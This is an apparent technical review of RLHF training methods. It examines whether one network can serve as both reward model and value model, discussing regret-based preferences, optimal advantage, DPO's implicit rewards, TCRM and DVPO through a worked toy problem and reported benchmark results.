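*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that the regret model works only if people have correct beliefs. For example, a person might want a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly think that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. They would then choose a segment in which the robot moves left. A learning algorithm that correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, and assumes the person believes the same, will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

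They propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

Σ r(s, a) + V(end)

Training fits r and V separately, so a mistaken belief about the grid can go into V without distorting r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted r then reflects the person's goals, assuming that a segment doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

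This is a good objection to inferring a goal directly from people's choices. It also means comparisons of unfinished behavior can contain information about both a reward and a value function. But that value function describes what the person expects, which may differ from what the policy will do.

### Judging a policy by how it will continue

Some later work includes the policy's behavior in the preference model. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes two quantities that earlier research had treated as equivalent. The optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), assumes optimal decisions after action a. The negative regret of a policy π, Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s), assumes π makes the later decisions.

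Optimal advantage and negative regret differ for the toy problem's opening A. Its optimal advantage is 0, because the best policy follows A with C. The early policy's negative regret is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, because that policy usually follows A with D. For opening B, both quantities are −1. So a person who imagines perfect continuations will choose A, while one who expects the early policy to continue will choose B.

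Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, RePO, trains the policy directly on comparisons, like DPO. It gives a reasoning step o, written after prefix s, the score

α [log(π\*(o | s) / π_ref(o | s)) − D]

Here α sets the strength of the KL penalty, π\* is the best policy under that penalty, and D measures how far the policy that generated the text departs from π\* in later steps. Training uses the current policy in place of π\*. DPO uses only the first term.

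With a 4-billion-parameter model, RePO won 55% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark after a correction for length, while DPO won 33%. But KTO, a method that doesn't use regret, did better than RePO on two other chat benchmarks and on all five math tests at that size. The training comparisons were synthetic, and the math ones ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. The results support RePO as a training method, but they give little information about how people choose.

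*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. It assumes people understand what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating, which is a weaker assumption than that they know the best policy.

### The earlier debate about live feedback

The argument about the optimal advantage is much the same as an earlier one about agents that learn from a person's live feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and sends signals of approval or disapproval. They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so a TAMER agent learns to predict the signal and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future signals. They wrote that using the signal as a reward would be "unnecessary extra computation", since the signal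 already defines a policy.

They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether feedback depends on the agent's earlier behavior. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts, depending on the group. In the third attempt it always behaved acceptably, and the researchers recorded the feedback on its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

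| Earlier behavior | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog perform badly praised the same step that the others punished. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy, Q^π − V^π. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage estimate in an actor-critic algorithm, so it needs no value model. With COACH, a robot learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers.

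The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but it only roughly matches the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual acceptable behavior has an advantage of about zero, yet it received the most negative average feedback.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if feedback equals the current policy's advantage, even though the algorithm also credits earlier actions with later feedback. The proof uses the fact that later advantages average to zero under the current policy.

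RLHF comparisons remove much of this dependence on the policy. A labeler who has come to expect better answers may judge both responses more harshly, but an equal change to both cancels in the comparison. For two complete responses to one prompt, the current policy's advantage also predicts the same choices as reward and regret, because V^π(x) cancels just as V\*(x) did.

### Optimal advantage and the value model's target

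Suppose that Knox and colleagues are right and the reward model learns the optimal advantage. It still wouldn't be estimating what PPO's value model estimates. The toy problem shows the difference, again without KL penalties:

| Quantity | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1 |
| Value under the early policy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value under the later policy | 1.8 | 1 |

The optimal advantage assumes that C will follow A, so it always favors A and stays the same while PPO changes the policy's values.

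The policy-dependent version of regret comes closer. The early policy's negative regret is −1.5 for A and −1 for B, which is its value at each prefix minus 2. If people compared unfinished responses and correctly predicted how the early policy would finish them, a model fitted to their choices would learn that policy's values, apart from an unknown constant for each prompt. After PPO changed the policy, the labels would still describe the early one, so the model would still rank B above A even when the later policy does better with A.

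## Can one model serve as both?

Once only the end token remains, the value function equals the reward model's score, as it did at AC under both policies. Earlier in the response, if the only reward comes at the end, the value model only has to predict the final score from a prefix, as *T1* notes. A reward model could plausibly learn to make this prediction too, and PPO would then need one fewer network.

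(Code that shares a network still has to set the value after the end token to 0, because the network's output there is the score.)

### The value under the best penalized policy

A second exact relation holds for the policy that earns the highest score after KL penalties. Suppose a policy has reached prefix s, and write z for the rest of the response. The expected return is

E[ r(x, y) − β log (π(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)) ]

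Now define Z(s) as the reference model's average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over its own continuations from s, and define a policy

π\*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log (π\*(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)) + β log Z(s). Substituting this for the score turns the expected return into

β log Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and its value is

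V\*(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(x, y)/β) | s ]

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula token by token. The derivation relies on each token fully determining the next prefix, which is true of text.

At prefix A, with β at 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × log(0.25e²⁰ + 0.75), or 1.86. The best policy almost always writes C there, which earns 2 and costs 0.14 in penalties. The early policy's value at A is 0.5. (V\* was 2 at A in the previous section because that version left out the penalty.)

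| β | V\* at A | V\* at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1 |

As β grows, V\* at A falls toward the reference model's plain average of 0.5, and B is the better opening at β = 1. V\* therefore depends on β and the reference model as well as on human comparisons.

Those two things stay fixed during training, though, and so does V\*. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with PPO, whose value target changes with every policy update. They train a network to predict the distribution of scores for the reference model's continuations of each prefix, then compute V\* from that distribution for any β. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a simpler method, which samples several responses from the reference model and averages over them to estimate V\* at the prompt. When β is small, a small sample can give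 a poor estimate. For example, four continuations from A all choose D 32% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 instead of 1.86.

A network that output V\* at every prefix would serve as both a reward model and a value function, because V\* for a finished response is the score. But it wouldn't be PPO's value model, which has to output 0.5 at A when training starts. It would also make PPO unnecessary, because multiplying each token's reference probability by exp(V\*/β) at the next prefix, then normalizing, gives the best policy directly. Zhou and colleagues generate text this way, and in one experiment a 1-billion-parameter value network steered a 70-billion-parameter language model.

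They warn against using the reference model's ordinary values instead, as some earlier methods did. The toy problem shows the danger. The policy opens with A only 0.7% of the time when steered by those values (0.5 at A and 1 at B), compared with 99.98% when steered by V\*.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that a trained policy can itself contain this information. They study DPO, which fits the policy directly to comparisons. For a whole response treated as one action, the optimal expected return is the reward, because nothing follows. For single tokens this is no longer true, and the relation becomes

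β log [π\*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] = Rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ)

where Rₜ leaves out the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the optimal advantage. In the toy problem it is 0.07 for A and 0.14 for C, and the total of 0.21 is AC's score of 2 minus the prompt's V\* of 1.79. Adding up these log ratios over a finished response therefore recovers its score, apart from a constant for each prompt. Comparisons never determined that constant anyway.

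Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed β and reference model, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal expected returns. So any language model's logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities, are the optimal expected returns for some reward function. But adding the same number to every logit at a prefix changes those returns and the reward they imply without changing the policy. The policy therefore determines the advantages, but recovering the values requires an extra assumption, such as that all the reward arrives at the end.

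Here the policy also serves as the reward model. The token-level numbers reflect optimal behavior under the KL penalty, whereas PPO's value model estimates the expected return of the current policy.

"From r to Q\*" gives mostly qualitative evidence that the token-level numbers are meaningful. In one example, a correct summary of a job offer was changed to give a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. Both errors showed up in the DPO model's log ratios. The paper also tests searching for responses that are likely under the DPO model, which in theory is the same as searching with the reward and V\*. Keeping five candidates during the search raised the win rate by 10% to 15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

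Nikulkov tested a DPO-style reward model on a larger scale. When it scored responses at their halfway point, it picked the preferred one in 73.6% to 79.8% of pairs, far more often than ordinary reward models did. The theory permits one network to do both jobs, but in this test the model's accuracy at the end token was 78.2% to 84.4%, lower than the ordinary reward model's for every base model.

### Training every output to predict the final score

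Nikulkov's own method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), keeps the ordinary reward model and its Bradley–Terry loss. Write r_k for the output after the k-th token of a response and r_K for the output at the end token. TCRM adds two losses for each response:

lookahead loss = Σ (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness loss = Σ (r_k − r_{k+1})²

Both sums run over every token before the end token. In each squared term, the code treats the later output as a fixed target, so the gradient changes only the earlier one. In the main experiments, the lookahead loss has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness loss 0.1.

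The lookahead loss and the smoothness loss are the two standard ways to train a value model. The lookahead loss fits every output to the full return, as with λ = 1, and the smoothness loss fits it to the next estimate, as with λ = 0. Nikulkov proves that the expected final score minimizes the lookahead loss, and that it also minimizes the smoothness loss if one solves for the outputs backward from the end token. The only difference from ordinary value training is that the target comes from the reward model's own final score, which is still being fitted to the comparisons.

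| Base model | End token, ordinary | End token, TCRM | Halfway, ordinary | Halfway, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

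The halfway accuracy rises at every model size, though only slightly for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the end-token accuracy barely changes. In one example, a response to a request for Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8. The model's output dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

The two jobs compete if the extra losses get too much weight. On Llama 3.1 8B, using the lookahead loss alone with a weight of 1 cut end-token accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%. Nikulkov writes that letting the gradient also change the final score makes this damage worse. The reported results contradict this unless two table captions were swapped, because accuracy with that change was 83.8% at the same weight.

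### One frozen model in PPO

Nikulkov then ran PPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one TCRM network as both reward model and value model. In one version, the network stayed frozen. In another, a small trainable adapter (LoRA) on top of the frozen network produced the value estimates.

| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM, frozen | TCRM with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory | 75.1 GB | 54.8 GB (−27%) | 54.9 GB (−27%) |
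| Time per step | 66.4 s | 54.1 s (−19%) | 67.7 s (+2%) |

Policies trained with a frozen TCRM scored about the same on a separate reward model as policies trained with ordinary PPO, and their KL divergence from the starting policy was 26% lower. Nikulkov suspects the divergence was lower because the value model no longer added noise from imperfect updates.

Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge, compared the adapter version with ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the adapter version's responses on 33.7% and ordinary PPO's on 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order of the two responses. Nikulkov calls the policies statistically equivalent, but the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a modest loss of quality could have gone unnoticed. The adapter version also doesn't save time. For the fully frozen version, which does, the evidence on quality comes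 from the other reward model's scores.

Three conditions made this test easier for the merged model.

First, Nikulkov moved the KL penalty from the reward to the policy's loss, partly so that TCRM could work as a value model. If the return included the penalty, the value of A under the later policy would be 1.70 instead of 1.8, and TCRM could not have learned that difference from its training.

Second, TCRM predicts how responses continue in its training data. If the comparisons came from the early policy, TCRM's output at A would be about 0.5 and would stay there after the policy had learned to follow A with C. Nikulkov acknowledges this shift and cites the PPO results as evidence that it does little harm. But those experiments used λ = 1, so the value estimates served only as a baseline and couldn't change the objective. The comparison was with ordinary PPO, so the results also don't show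 whether a plain average of scores would have worked as well.

Nikulkov reports that after training on Skywork data, halfway accuracy was 84.6% on Skywork and 58.0% on Helpful-Harmless, a drop similar to the one at the end token. This tests the model on new text, but the responses are already written, so it doesn't test whether the model's outputs match what a changed policy would write next.

Third, TCRM's outputs only approximate expected scores, because they vary too little. The final score tends to be above an earlier output that is already high and below one that is low, a pattern that true expected scores would not show. The outputs also start too low for responses that people chose and too high for those they rejected, but I don't count that as a flaw, because a perfect value model would do the same. At A, for example, the correct value of 0.5 is too low for AC and too high for AD.

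In the same test, ordinary value models needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, but pretraining the value model by freezing the policy for the first 25 steps led to a worse policy than training both from the start. This seems to contradict the ByteDance experiments. λ is again the likely explanation, because with λ at 1 bad early estimates couldn't bias the policy toward stopping, so the freeze only deprived it of 25 steps of learning.

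### Replacing the reward model with a value model

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), goes further. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the summarization reproduction.) It argues that once people have finished labeling, training a reward model and then a value model adds no new information about what people prefer, so developers might as well train a value model directly on the preference data.

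Decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO) trains a "global value model" before PPO and then freezes it. The model learns from bootstrapped targets to estimate the expected return after each token. Its input also includes sample question-and-answer pairs from a policy, which are meant to show how that policy behaves. PPO uses the frozen model's estimate as the advantage, and the training code doesn't load a reward model.

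| Starting model | Benchmark | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | Arena-Hard | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | Arena-Hard | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 36.3 | 39.2 |
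| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

These are win rates on chat prompts, as judged by a language model. The base models went through supervised fine-tuning before PPO or DVPO. DVPO has the highest win rate in every row, but the gaps for the 8-billion-parameter base model are far too small to be meaningful on benchmarks of 500 and 805 prompts. DVPO also used 34% less memory than PPO and took 43% less time per step at 3 billion parameters, and used 23% less memory and took 32% less time per step at 8 billion.

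DVPO's larger wins were on the two instruction-tuned models, where an existing reward model, UltraRM, scored the responses used to train the value model. In these cases, DVPO still used a reward model, but earlier in the pipeline.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also trained a value model without a reward model, labeling each preferred response +1 and each rejected one −1. It was about as accurate at picking preferred responses. But a response's label depends on which response it is compared with. In the toy problem, BC's average label is +0.46 against AD and −0.46 against AC. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, takes the other response's score into account.

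### Equal information, different functions

PPO's value model is never trained on human labels, so it gets no new information about people's preferences. It does get new information about the policy, because each new response that the frozen reward model scores is evidence of what the current policy tends to write. The preference dataset can't contain that evidence.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also argue that rewards hardly depend on the policy, because a finished answer is equally good whichever policy generated it. This is true of finished answers but not of prefixes such as A.

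Their lemma is meant to settle the matter. Write Q^π for the expected return after a token if policy π writes the rest. The lemma assumes that:

1. the reward model is within ε_R of the true reward;
2. the value estimate derived from the reward model and the pretrained value model are both within ε_Q of Q^π;
3. no new rewards arrive during training.

The lemma concludes that the two estimates give nearly the same policy gradient, and exactly the same one as the errors vanish. But this follows directly from the second assumption, since two numbers that are each within ε_Q of a third can't be more than 2ε_Q apart. The lemma assumes that preference data can produce a value model that accurate, which is the question at issue.

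The assumption also has to hold for every policy PPO produces during training. One fixed number at A can't be close to both the early policy's 0.5 and the later policy's 1.8. The best compromise, 1.15, is 0.65 away from each.

The sample question-and-answer pairs could solve this if the model learned to infer from them how the policy would continue. The proof includes these samples in the prefix to simplify the notation. But Huang, Wang and colleagues call their value model "policy-agnostic" when they explain its accuracy, and a model that ignores the policy can't be right about A both early and late in training.

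A stale estimate does more damage here than in Nikulkov's runs. Suppose the frozen model has learned the early policy's values. DVPO correctly makes C more likely after A, but at the prompt it favors B over A, because the model values B at 1 and A at 0.5. It still favors B after the policy has learned to follow A with C, so the policy ends up with responses that score 1 when it could have scored 2. With TCRM and λ at 1, the stale 0.5 is only a baseline, and AC still receives its reward of 2 at the end.

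### The wrong test for a critic

Huang, Wang and colleagues compared their value model with PPO's by averaging each model's token-level estimates over a response and checking how often the preferred response had the higher average. Their model was right 68.1% of the time with Llama 3 8B, compared with 60.6% for PPO's. On new prompts from Helpful-Harmless data, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%.

Reward models are tested on preference accuracy, and a perfect value model can fail that test. If ten filler tokens follow the opening in the toy problem, the early policy's correct values along AC are 0.5 until C appears, so they average well below 1. The values along BC average exactly 1, so averaging ranks BC above AC even though AC has the higher score. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PPO's value model best predicts returns for text its own policy is likely to write, but the test used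 responses from other models.

A suitable test would have been to compare the estimates with the policy's own completions, as Li and colleagues did. *TPPO* (2026) does this for its value model on math, puzzle and coding answers, but only for some prompts and positions because the comparison takes a lot of compute.

Testing a value model as a reward model is fairer than the reverse, because a value model's estimate at the end of a response should match the response's score. On RewardBench, the Llama-based value model did better than a reward model trained on the same data on hard chat (67.5% to 58.5%) and reasoning (79.2% to 65.4%), but worse on easy chat (88.3% to 95.5%) and safety (66.8% to 73.9%). These results are decent evidence that a value model can judge finished text.

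### From "interchangeable" to "informationally equivalent"

The first version of the paper, *Lean and Mean* (2025), made a stronger claim, calling pretrained reward models and value models "functionally interchangeable." It presented this as a theorem, whose proof concluded that both lead to the same optimal policy. The later version calls the two training procedures "informationally equivalent" and explicitly says it isn't claiming that rewards and values are identical. It also includes the assumption about both value estimates in the lemma, whereas the first version derived one of them from the reward model during the proof.

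The new wording is much easier to defend, but the revision is incomplete. The later version's conclusion still says the analysis proves "the functional equivalence of reward and value models", and the abstract of *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* on the ICLR website still calls learning a value model during PPO "redundant".

Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the preference data must cover the relevant responses, but they reply that reward models need diverse data too. That reply is fair for finished responses, but a value model also has to cover the ways each policy might continue a partial one. They also concede that a frozen value model may fail if the policy changes a lot, and that it can't fully use new feedback.

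The suggested remedy is to refresh the value model now and then with newly collected preferences. New preferences would help correct errors about what people want. But they aren't needed to keep up with a changed policy, because a frozen reward model can score the policy's new responses without them, as ordinary PPO already does on every batch.

### When to merge them

A merged model is safest in a run like Nikulkov's, where the return includes the actual end-token score, λ is 1, and the reward excludes the KL penalty. Errors in the model's estimates at earlier tokens then only increase the number of samples training needs. At the start, the merged model has an advantage over a separate value model because its estimates and scores share the same zero point. It should do best when the policy stays close to the models that generated the compared responses, as in a short run with small updates.

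Lowering λ makes stale value estimates harmful, and long responses make the problem worse. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the frozen network still assigns 0.5 to A and 1 to B while the later policy trains. With no filler tokens, PPO correctly favors A. With 18 filler tokens between the opening and the second choice, the real return has a weight of 38%, and PPO favors B.

Merging should also fail when the frozen estimate replaces the score altogether, unless the estimate tracks the policy. It is of little use when a program checks the answers, since there may be no learned reward model to merge with.

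For long responses or large policy changes, Nikulkov's adapter version is probably the better choice. The frozen weights keep the scores fixed while the adapter learns the current policy's returns. This version needs almost no more memory than the fully frozen one, but in Nikulkov's unoptimized code it lost the frozen version's time savings.
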